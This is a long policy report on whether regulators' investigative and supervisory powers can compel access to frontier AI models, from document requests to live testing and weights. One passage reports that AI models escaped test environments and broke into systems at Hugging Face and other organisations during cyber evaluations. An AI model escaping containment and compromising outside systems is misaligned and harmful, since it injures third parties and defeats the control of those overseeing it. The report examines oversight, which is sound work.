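# Using competition-style investigative powers to compel access to frontier AI models

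## What does it mean to compel access to a frontier model?

Competition authorities, financial supervisors and some other regulators have legal powers to make companies answer questions and hand over files, and sometimes data and software. A company that refuses risks a fine or a court order. Since about 2023, lawyers and policy researchers have asked whether powers like these could reach the most advanced AI systems, so that officials could test the systems themselves instead of relying on what developers choose to report.

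An AI *model* is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. *Frontier models* are the most capable of these at a given time, though the group has no exact boundary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of developers, includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

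Laws on frontier models need a threshold that officials can check. The AI Act puts extra duties on models "with systemic risk", which a Commission notice in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* equates with models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the US, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" from classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can report its training computation in a letter, but nobody can know whether a model crosses the American threshold without running it, so the US government needs access even to learn which models its scheme covers.

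Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called *model weights*, until the model's outputs improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on releasing models openly, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. *Source code* is the readable instructions that tell computers how to train the model, run it and filter what it produces. Some developers publish their weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did so with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A regulator with enough computers can test a model like that without asking anyone, so compulsion matters for closed models, whose weights stay on machines that the developer controls.

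### What an evaluation involves

An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it can fail, or what effects it might have, and it can take place before or after release. One of the simplest kinds is based on capture the flag, a training game from computer security. Evaluators hide a "flag", typically a short string of text, in a computer system where the model can reach it by exploiting a weakness. They give the model a way to type commands and tell it to find the flag. Scoring needs no judgement because the model either returns the string or doesn't.

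*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on an Anthropic model in April 2026. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also built a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts.

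Those numbers depend on how hard the evaluators tried. The institute let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on each attempt at the network exercise, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. Somebody testing the same model on a small budget through an ordinary customer account would have got a lower score and might have underestimated it. Commercial models also have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version partly measures those refusals. Tests become too easy as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that by May 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in one of the institute's test suites. An authority that wants to evaluate frontier models therefore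 has to keep writing new tests and needs continuing access to the models.

### The ladder of access

Compelling access can mean anything from making a firm answer a letter to making it hand over a copy of the model. These demands can usefully be sorted by how much control the firm gives up.

| Rung | What the authority gets | An example with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers | Written or spoken replies to questions | How much computation the training took; what staff saw the model do |
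| 2. Documents | Records that the firm keeps | Internal test reports; emails about a decision to release |
| 3. Datasets | Bulk data that officials can analyse for themselves | Training data; raw logs of past evaluations |
| 4. Source code | The firm's programs in readable form | The code that trains the model or filters its answers |
| 5. A test run by the firm | Results that did not exist before the demand | The developer's score on hacking tasks that the authority chose |
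| 6. Live use of the system | The chance to operate it | Officials sending their own prompts and reading the replies |
| 7. The weights | A copy of the model | Officials running and altering the model on their own computers |

On the first four rungs, the developer passes on what it already knows or holds, even if putting an answer together takes work. On the fifth, the developer has to run a test to find something out, and the authority has to trust that it did so properly and with enough effort. Only the sixth allows a *regulator-run evaluation*, a test that a public authority, or experts it appoints, designs and carries out.

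Live use can involve black-box or white-box access. With *black-box access*, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. *White-box access* also lets the evaluator examine the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. A developer can allow this on its own machines without releasing a copy of the model, so deep access doesn't always require the seventh rung. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules for the AI Act's enforcement powers, lists API access, access to weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model among the things the Commission may ask for.

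The ladder measures what the firm gives up, which is not quite the same as what the authority learns. An authority can learn more from a few frank internal emails than from a week of prompting. How much it learns from source code depends on the product. The rules that govern a conventional program, such as a trading algorithm, are written in its code, and an expert who reads the code carefully can work out most of what the program will do. A frontier model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which nobody can read in that way. An authority with the power to inspect source code could therefore collect every line a developer has and still not know whether the model can break into a network.

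### Investigation and supervision

The level of access an authority can compel, and when, depends a good deal on whether it is investigating or supervising. An *investigation* is an inquiry into a suspected breach or some other defined subject, and it eventually ends. *Supervision* is continuing oversight of a firm that holds a licence or that the law has singled out, and it does not require a suspected breach.

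The US Supreme Court distinguished supervision from law enforcement in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), which FindLaw reproduces. In 2005, New York's attorney general wrote to several national banks asking for non-public information about their lending and threatened a subpoena if they declined. The banks' federal supervisor objected that only it could examine them. Justice Scalia's majority opinion traced the supervisor's role to an old right of "visitation", under which the king could look into the affairs of any corporation, much as a church oversaw its own institutions. A visitor "may inspect books and records at any time for any or no reason". A law enforcer, by contrast, has to bring a case, and a judge limits the search for evidence.

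New York could therefore sue the banks but could not subpoena them on its own authority. The result is slightly awkward, since subpoenas are an investigator's tool in most fields and the Court was interpreting one banking statute. The Court's test depends on which power the state is invoking, regardless of what it is asking for, and that test applies more readily to other fields than the outcome does.

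Competition law is the usual model for investigation. A competition authority has no standing relationship with most of the firms it deals with; a cement maker, for example, doesn't need its permission to sell cement. The authority steps in when it suspects a cartel or an abuse of market power, and the proof is usually in the files of companies that have reason to withhold it. Legislatures have therefore given these authorities strong powers, limited each use to a stated subject, and let the firm see and answer the case against it. The Commission's procedure for fining AI developers follows that pattern. It includes a formal opening of proceedings, preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply and a right to see the file. One exception to the pattern is that the US Federal Trade Commission, which sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, can order firms to answer questions for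 a study without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

Banking is the model for supervision because a bank needs a licence to operate and its failure can hurt many people who never dealt with it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as combining access to non-public information "outside the normal investigatory process" with discretion about what to do with it. Bank supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at any level and look at new products before they reach the market. Wills would establish a similar relationship with frontier developers by, for example, forbidding training runs above a set size unless the developer submits to supervision.

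*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed a supervisory authority that could request information, investigate sites and, where the law required licences, revoke them as financial regulators do. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Wills acknowledges the risks that officials could grow too close to the industry, use their discretion arbitrarily, or become a target for hackers who want the information developers have shown them. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the proposal, argues that supervision is justified only where no other form of regulation can do the job, and that frontier AI is such a case.

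For evaluations, investigative and supervisory powers differ largely in timing. A test of dangerous capabilities is most useful before release, when the developer may have broken no rule, leaving a competition-style investigator with nothing to investigate. A supervisor could ask for the test anyway, but only once a legislature had placed AI developers under supervision. Competition authorities already have their powers and can use them on AI developers as on any other firm, which makes the competition model attractive but may also make it a poor fit.

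### Access by agreement

So far governments have mostly gained access to frontier models by asking for it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They gave this deep access without a court order, whereas a developer under compulsion might hand over only what the order lists.

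The weakness of the arrangement is that the developer can refuse access or set its terms. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors usually get non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessors publish. The Next Web reported that in the months before August 2026, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

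The US government still relies on developers' consent for access to frontier models. The June 2026 executive order offers developers a voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The section on the framework expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House then decided to show the details only to companies that might take part. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September) reports that six companies have signed a pledge that includes independent audits.

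By then, a run of accidents had strengthened the case for compulsion. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and announced on 30 July that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Meta reported a similar breach a week later (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", referring to the OpenAI breach.

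Benifei's complaint is about the most basic level of access, and a duty to report incidents or a power to demand answers would have met it. The accidents are weaker evidence for powers of deeper access, and in one respect they count against such powers, because the harm came from safety testing. An authority that runs its own evaluations of hacking ability takes on the same danger and would need to contain it better than the developers did.

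### Evidence and experiment

Higher levels of access raise the legal question of whether a power to obtain evidence about a product extends to experimenting on it. This question mostly doesn't arise at lower levels. An official could learn how safe a car is by reading the maker's crash-test reports or by crashing one of its cars, but these are different acts.

One view is that the distinction between existing records and new test results shouldn't matter much. A model's reply to a prompt is information about the model, the developer can produce it at will, and an authority that can only collect existing records will never learn more than the developer thought to test. The opposing view is that an experiment makes the firm supply something it never had, on its own expensive machines and with some risk to outsiders. Experiments also have no obvious end. A document search ends when the documents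 run out, but the UK institute's results were still climbing when it stopped at 100 million tokens, and an evaluator could always ask for more.

The AI Act expressly empowers the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, so in the EU only the limits of that power are open to dispute. An authority without such a clause would have to derive the power from statutes written to deal with matters such as price-fixing or bank records.

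## What documents, data and code can competition authorities demand?

The European Commission enforces the EU's bans on cartels and on abuse of market power, and most of its evidence-gathering powers come from Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in May 2004. By August 2024 it had adopted 225 enforcement decisions under the regulation, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). The regulation's articles on investigation never mention algorithms, models or source code, and the Commission now concedes in *EU Antitrust procedural rules* that its tools "were designed for paper-based investigations". They still give it broad access to a company's computer systems because the drafters used very general wording.

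### Requests and interviews in the EU

Much of an investigation happens by letter. Under Article 18, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2009), the Commission can ask a firm for "all necessary information" by simple request or by binding decision. A simple request includes the legal basis, the purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. The firm may decline to answer, but it risks a fine for a misleading answer. A binding decision includes the same details, along with notice of the firm's right to go to the Court of Justice. The firm must reply completely and on time, or face a fine and daily penalties.

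The Commission can send these letters to customers and competitors as well as suspects, and their answers often help it decide what to ask the suspect next. "Information" also covers more than existing paperwork. A firm may have to explain how a system works or extract years of transactions from a database. The Commission can therefore use Article 18 to obtain answers, bulk datasets and, arguably, source code if the case really needs it.

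The Commission can also investigate a whole industry through a sector inquiry under Article 17. It needs some sign that competition isn't working, such as rigid prices, but doesn't need to suspect any particular firm. During the inquiry, it can issue binding requests and carry out inspections. This is the EU competition power closest to supervision, though it ends in a report and creates no ongoing relationship with the firms.

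The regulation gives the Commission only weak powers to question people. Article 19 lets it interview anyone who consents, but officials can put compulsory questions to staff only during an inspection, and only about facts or documents connected with the inspection's subject. An AI developer's engineers may know things about a model that nobody wrote down, and they could refuse an Article 19 interview.

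### Inspections and the copying of digital data

An inspection begins with a decision that states its subject, purpose and starting date. Inspectors may enter the premises, examine the "books and other records related to the business, irrespective of the medium", copy them, seal rooms or files, and ask staff for explanations. If the firm resists, the member state has to help, with the police if necessary. A national judge may check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive but can't question whether the inspection is needed. To search a manager's home, the Commission needs a reasonable suspicion that relevant records are there, and a judge has to approve the search beforehand.

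According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021, revised March 2024), inspectors may search a firm's servers, laptops, phones and cloud services, including employees' own devices if staff use them for work and the inspectors find them on the premises. They can use the firm's search functions or bring their own forensic software, which makes exact duplicates of data and recovers deleted files. The firm must provide staff to help, and they may have to block user accounts, disconnect machines from the network, remove drives, or give the inspectors administrator rights.

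If the inspectors haven't finished reviewing the data by the end of the visit, they can seal a copy of the remainder in an envelope, take it to Brussels and invite the firm to watch them continue there. Before anything enters the case file, the firm can object that an item is legally privileged or unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then take two identical encrypted copies of the final selection, give the firm another, and wipe their own equipment.

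The note's list of things staff may have to do includes "running specific commands on the IT systems to gather information". The note explains how inspectors exercise their right to examine and copy records, so these commands are for finding records that already exist. Typing a prompt into a model could also be described as running a command to gather information, but stretching the item to cover thousands of attempts at a hacking exercise would require the company to host an experiment as well as assist a search.

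There is a better argument that inspectors could copy a model's weights, which are files on a storage medium and certainly related to the business. But inspectors collect records because they document what a firm did or agreed, and a reader can learn nothing from weights until somebody runs the model, which makes them an unusual kind of record. Article 28 adds a practical obstacle, because the Commission may use what it collects only for the original purpose of the collection. Officials who obtained weights in an abuse-of-dominance case couldn't pass them to colleagues investigating whether the model helps people build weapons.

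The European Commission wants to modernise these powers. Its call for evidence, *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), describes "data inflation" as a problem and suggests three additions: orders to preserve information, inspections that don't depend on entering a building and cover records wherever the firm stores them, and a power to summon people for questioning. The last would close the gap in Article 19, but none would let officials test software.

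Companies have been receptive, with conditions. The law firm Hogan Lovells found broad support in the consultation for faster evidence gathering, including requests based on search terms and remote inspections, provided that the Commission strengthens protection for privacy, privilege and the rights of defence. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that a proposal was due in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states expected from 2027, so the 2003 rules will stay in use for some time.

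### American demands, reports and second requests

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department and also polices unfair or deceptive business practices. Its main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the FTC may issue one when it has "reason to believe" that a person may hold "any documentary material or tangible things", or have any information, relevant to unfair or deceptive practices or to antitrust violations. Because the recipient need only be believed to hold relevant evidence, companies not accused of wrongdoing can and often do receive demands.

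The statute defines "documentary material" to include logs, electronic files and data compilations in any medium, so it covers databases and probably source code. It doesn't define "tangible things", a term Congress added in 1994, according to the U.S. Code's editorial notes. The term most naturally means physical objects, such as a product sample. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has an equivalent power under *Civil investigative demands*, another section of the U.S. Code, which covers documentary material and information but doesn't mention tangible things.

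The recipient of an FTC demand may have to produce documents for inspection and copying, submit tangible things, file written reports or answers, and testify. The list does not include operating a product for the agency or letting the agency operate it. A lawyer for the FTC could reply that the agency can order a written report on a test and get the same result. The FTC also has to describe each class of documents or things with "definiteness and certainty", in the words of the U.S. Code. This is easy for emails about a product launch and harder for an exploratory evaluation, where the tester decides what to try next after seeing the last result.

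Section 6(b) of the FTC Act separately lets the FTC order companies to file special reports or written answers to specific questions about their business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC usually uses this power to study an industry. In July 2024, for example, it sent orders to eight companies, including Mastercard and the consultancy McKinsey, about products that use personal data to set individual prices, and it published initial findings in January 2025. The FTC receives answers and documents in response to such orders, but any descriptions of how software behaves are the companies' own.

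Mergers give the agencies a different kind of leverage. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days. During that wait, the agency reviewing the deal can issue a "second request" for more information and documents. The companies then can't close until they have substantially complied and, normally, another 30 days have passed. Second requests are burdensome and can bring in millions of documents, along with sales data and descriptions of internal databases. Companies comply because they want to close the deal. This power depends on a pending deal, so it doesn't reach a developer that grows without mergers or acquisitions.

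### The UK's document powers

Once the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, section 26 of the Competition Act 1998 lets it send anyone a written notice requiring specified documents or information. It can take copies, ask for an explanation of a document, and make the recipient say where a missing document is. It can also compel interviews, which the European Commission can't, and inspect premises with or without a warrant, depending on the circumstances.

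Under the Act, a document includes "information recorded in any form". Information includes "estimates and forecasts", so the CMA can make a firm work out something it has never written down. The wording would cover an estimate of how a model would perform on a hacking test.

### How authorities have examined algorithms

Authorities have used these powers against firms whose products are largely software, but the software often hardly mattered to the case. In 2016 the CMA fined Trod, a company that sold posters on Amazon's UK site, £163,371 for fixing prices with a rival, GB eye. The two firms had set automatic repricing software so that neither undercut the other. The offence was the agreement between people, so once investigators had evidence of it, they needed to know little about the software beyond how the firms had set it up.

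Internal documents can also reveal an algorithm that no outsider would have noticed. In its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, the FTC described a secret pricing program called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, Nessie predicted where other shops would follow a price rise, raised Amazon's price there, and brought the company more than $1 billion. Amazon disputes the account. The FTC could hardly have learned of Nessie by browsing Amazon's site, because customers see only the resulting prices.

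The European Commission's 2017 Google Shopping decision depended much more on data. The Commission believed that Google's search engine displayed Google's own price-comparison service prominently and demoted rival services. To prove this, it gathered 5.2 terabytes of search results from around 1.7 billion queries, or about three kilobytes per query, which is enough to list what appeared and where. Using evidence like this, it found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results.

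The Commission next used click data, surveys and experiments to show that a result's ranking affected how many clicks it received. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks, though they may simply have been the best results. But moving the same result from first to third place cut its clicks by about half, which relevance couldn't explain. The Commission also drew on Google's own documents and questionnaires sent to several hundred companies. It fined Google €2.42 billion, and the EU's courts upheld the fine in 2021 and 2024.

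The Commission's published list of evidence doesn't include source code. The Commission didn't need it, because the search engine's records of billions of real queries showed its behaviour in far more detail than any test officials could have run. But this approach was slow. Investigations of this kind take five years on average, and the search engine investigation took more than seven, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025).

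Amazon sells goods itself and also hosts independent sellers, whose orders and prices it can see. The European Commission suspected that it used the sellers' private data to compete with them, and analysed a sample of more than 80 million transactions and around 100 million product listings from Amazon's European sites. In November 2020 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon's retail business systematically fed detailed, up-to-date seller data into its algorithms and used it to choose products, set prices and manage stock.

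The Commission examined the inputs to Amazon's algorithm, whereas in Google's case it mostly examined the outputs. It never had to defend its analysis in court, because in December 2022 it accepted binding promises from Amazon, including one to stop using sellers' non-public data in its retail business, and closed the case without a fine or a finding that Amazon had broken the law. The dataset led to a settlement, so it is weaker evidence than Google Shopping that such an analysis would survive a challenge in court.

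**Trivago.** The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission went further into the workings of a ranking algorithm in its case against the hotel-comparison site Trivago. It sued Trivago in 2018 under consumer law for misleading people into thinking that the site highlighted the cheapest offer for a room. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee for each click on their offer, and the size of the fee influenced which offer Trivago put on top.

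The Federal Court of Australia heard expert evidence from computer scientists on how Trivago's algorithm chose the top offer and how much weight it gave each factor. The judge found that the booking sites' payments were a very significant factor. Trivago's own data showed that the top offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. The court ruled against Trivago in January 2020, an appeal failed that November, and in 2022 the court imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million. The experts could determine how much the payments counted because the algorithm scored offers on a limited set of inputs.

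In Google Shopping and Amazon, the authorities reached the third rung of the ladder of access, bulk datasets. In Trivago, the authority also gained access to the logic of the algorithm, which is usually why authorities want source code. None of the three authorities used legal powers to operate the firm's live system. Investigators can search Google, look up hotels on Trivago or use a public chatbot without such powers. But an unreleased model has no public version, and the firm does not have billions of its past answers to hand over.

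### What the authorities say about method

In their joint study *Algorithms and Competition* (November 2019), the French and German competition authorities expected existing law and the usual tools to be adequate for the cases they had seen so far. They suggested starting with ordinary evidence about what an algorithm is for and how the firm uses it. If that isn't enough, they wrote, investigators can read the source code, compare real past inputs with the resulting outputs, simulate the algorithm's behaviour on inputs they generate themselves, or compare the algorithm with a simpler one that people can interpret.

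Google Shopping is close to the second method. The third is effectively an evaluation, though the authorities listed it as one more technique for analyzing evidence they already had. That is more or less accurate for a pricing program, because an investigator with a copy of the code and its data may be able to run the simulation on an office computer without the firm's help. With a closed frontier model, the same method would require live use of the model or a copy of its weights, the top two rungs of the ladder.

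In January 2021, the CMA published a paper on how algorithms can reduce competition and harm consumers. It separated techniques that work from outside a company, such as mystery shopping with fake accounts and automated collection of web pages, from those that need the company's data or code. Outside techniques are cheap and don't alert the firm, but they reveal only what the firm shows its users. To use techniques that need data or code, the CMA still had to rely on powers written for documents and information. Three years later, Parliament gave it an explicit power to order tests, in a separate law for the largest digital firms.

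## Can regulators make a firm run tests or open its live systems?

The CMA's power to order tests comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It is one of four recent laws that combine the usual powers of a competition investigation, such as binding information requests and fines for misleading answers, with some access to running software. The EU passed two of the others in 2022. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal and harmful material online and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers similar ground to the DSA.

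The powers vary in what sets them off and in who sits at the controls.

| Provision | When the authority can use it | What the firm must provide | Who operates the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, Article 21 | Whenever the Commission needs it for its duties under the act | Data, algorithms, information about testing, explanations | The text leaves this open |
| DSA, Article 40 | To check compliance, on a reasoned request | Data, through an interface that the request specifies; explanations of algorithms | The firm, while officials query its data |
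| DSA, Article 72 | To monitor compliance | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations | The text leaves this open |
| DMA, Article 23, and DSA, Article 69 | During an inspection | Access to IT systems and algorithms, with explanations | The text leaves this open |
| UK 2024 Act, section 69 | To use the CMA's digital markets powers, or decide whether to | New information, including the results of a test | The firm |
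| UK 2024 Act, section 71 | After the firm fails to comply with a section 69 notice | Access to premises, equipment and services | The firm, while officials watch |
| Online Safety Act, section 100 | To use Ofcom's online safety powers, or decide whether to | A live remote view of a system or test | The firm, while officials watch |

None of these provisions requires the authority to suspect a breach of the main rules first, so they look more like supervision than the older competition powers do. However, a judge who has to authorise force during an EU inspection can ask about the grounds for suspicion.

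### Access to algorithms under the two EU acts

Article 21 of the DMA lets the Commission require "all necessary information", as competition law does. It also lets the Commission require "access to any data and algorithms" and information about testing, and ask for explanations of them (EUR-Lex, 2022). The Commission can do this before it opens proceedings. A company that ignores a binding demand risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies.

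"Information about testing" most naturally means information about tests the company has already run, and it doesn't obviously oblige a gatekeeper to run new ones at the Commission's request. Officials could still learn a lot from existing tests, because large platforms constantly show different versions of a page to different groups of users and compare the results.

Officials who wanted to run an experiment would do better to rely on Article 21's phrase "access to … algorithms", which could mean reading an algorithm or using it. The DMA's inspection article gives some support to the wider meaning. It lets inspectors copy business records in any medium, which would include source code, and separately lets them require access to the company's IT system and algorithms. The second power would add little if it only covered reading. But Article 21 is about requests for information, and a legislature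 can easily write an explicit power to compel tests, as the British Parliament later did. The wider meaning seems defensible if staff spend an afternoon running officials' inputs through a ranking system, but much harder to defend if officials want weeks of experiments on the company's hardware.

Access also doesn't settle what officials should measure. In April 2024 Andreas Schwab, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking for principles for testing whether gatekeepers comply, according to Agence Europe's *Andreas Schwab calls on European Commission to establish precise principles*. He complained that the DMA, unlike the DSA, doesn't oblige companies to hand over certain crucial information. One of his examples was the rule against gatekeepers favouring their own services. Compliance with that rule can be hard to test even though anyone can see search results,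 because two competent testers may disagree about what a neutral page would have looked like.

The DSA is more detailed. Under Article 40, as published by the Council of the EU (2022), the Commission can make a reasoned request for any data it needs to assess compliance, and can specify the interface, including an API. A platform must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. The Commission has to take account of trade secrets and the security of the service. Independent researchers can also get data under Article 40. If complying would expose secrets or create security weaknesses, the article provides a procedure for a platform to ask for changes to a researcher's request, but not to the Commission's.

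Under Article 72, the Commission can order a provider to give access to its "databases and algorithms". It can appoint outside experts to help, and fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 1% of its turnover. The largest services also have to assess their own risks, submit to independent audits and pay the Commission an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. This gives the Commission a standing relationship with these services that competition authorities lack, and it can ask to see an algorithm as part of routine monitoring.

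### The Commission's demands to X

The Commission has used some of these powers on X, formerly Twitter. It opened proceedings in December 2023, partly over X's recommender, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. On 17 January 2025 it took three further steps. It gave X until 15 February to supply internal documents about the recommender and recent changes to it, according to EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act*. It also issued a "retention order" requiring X to keep documents about any future changes until the end of 2025, unless the investigation finished sooner. Finally, it asked for access to certain commercial APIs for "direct fact-finding" on content moderation and on how accounts go viral. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*, reported that the prominence of certain accounts was among the Commission's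 concerns.

Any authority that wants to test software will need something like the retention order, because a company can change a recommender at any time. Officials who run a test in June may learn little about what users saw in January. If the company kept no records of its changes, it could truthfully answer every question about its current system, and investigators would still have no way to reconstruct the old one.

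The API request came closest to letting officials use a live system. They could write their own queries and see the answers without X's staff choosing what to include, as on the sixth rung of the ladder of access. But the access was closer in substance to the third rung, bulk data, because an interface of this kind typically returns posts and figures such as views and replies. With enough of these, officials could compare how far similar posts from different accounts had spread and infer something about the recommender. They couldn't invent a user and see what the recommender picked for it. The request is also a weak precedent for opening up something a company keeps private, because the Commission was asking for commercial APIs that X already offered to customers.

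Later developments mostly concerned other matters. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. X.AI Holdings, a company in the same group, sued in February 2026 to annul a decision imposing a fine, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). In July the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

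Since 2024, X's users have been able to use its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, to generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to IT-Online. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. In January 2026 the Commission extended the retention order to all of X's internal documents and data on Grok until the end of the year, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. On 26 January it opened a second investigation. It also widened the first to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

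According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Grok investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok into its service, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying features that would have a critical impact on those risks. The reporting duty applies before release, but it doesn't by itself let officials examine the feature early.

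Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that X's three annual risk reports were inadequate because none mentioned Grok, a service integrated into X, as a potential risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", yet users went on to generate at least 23,000 such images with Grok. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or only needs to enforce the ones it has. The episode shows that a regulator learns little from self-assessment when the firm decides what to assess. But Grok was open to ordinary users and officials could have typed the same prompts, so a lack of legal access wasn't the main obstacle.

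By 3 December 2026 the Commission had not decided the Grok case. Its list of main enforcement steps under the DSA, updated on 6 November, includes no findings against X about the recommender, nearly two years after the demand for API access. That API request is the only one of its kind listed. The list also records no inspection of any platform, although eucrim reported that the Commission planned inspections and an analysis of TikTok's algorithms when it opened an inquiry in December 2024 into TikTok's handling of elections. The Commission may have taken steps that it didn't announce, but its public cases have relied mainly on written evidence. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), on scam advertisements, draws on public evidence, Meta's replies to information requests, and complaints passed on by regulators in Ireland,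 Czechia and Austria.

Regulators can learn a lot from written evidence. In November 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" by recommending more and more of what they have already watched, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. But that kind of evidence exists only because millions of people already use the feed, and an unreleased model has no such users.

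The DSA now reaches one frontier developer, OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. If the Commission asked OpenAI for the kind of interface it requested from X, officials would get black-box access to the model, because X's API retrieves existing posts while a model's API produces a new answer to each prompt. OpenAI could object that a power over "data" doesn't extend to making its model generate more of it. The Commission could then turn to Article 72, which refers to algorithms. In either case it would have to tie the request to OpenAI's duties under the DSA, which attach to a service that people are using, so it would need the AI Act to reach a model still in the laboratory.

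### Tests on demand in the UK

The 2024 Act leaves much less to interpretation. Part 1, *Digital Markets*, covers firms that the CMA designates because of their strong and lasting power in a digital market. Section 69, in force since 1 January 2025, lets the CMA send an information notice to any person, designated or not, if the information is relevant to its work under Part 1. The notice can require the recipient to generate information, to collect information that it wouldn't otherwise collect, and to "perform a specified demonstration or test".

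The CMA can also require a firm to vary its usual conduct towards some or all of its users, which amounts to ordering a live experiment on the public. For example, it could order a search engine to swap two results for a sample of users and report how their clicks changed. The European Commission used this kind of evidence in Google Shopping. An outside tester can't run such an experiment, because only the firm can change what its users see.

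If a designated firm, or one under investigation for a breach, doesn't comply with a notice, section 71 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gives officials access to its premises, equipment, services and staff. Officials may use this access only to supervise the generation of information, observe how the firm treats its users, or observe a test "performed by the undertaking", meaning the firm. So even after a firm has defied the CMA, its own staff still run the test. Parliament evidently considered giving officials access to live systems and chose to let them observe rather than operate them.

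The CMA can use section 71 to demand remote access to services and information wherever the firm keeps them, but not to enter premises or examine equipment abroad. For an American AI company, remote access could matter more than a right to visit its London office.

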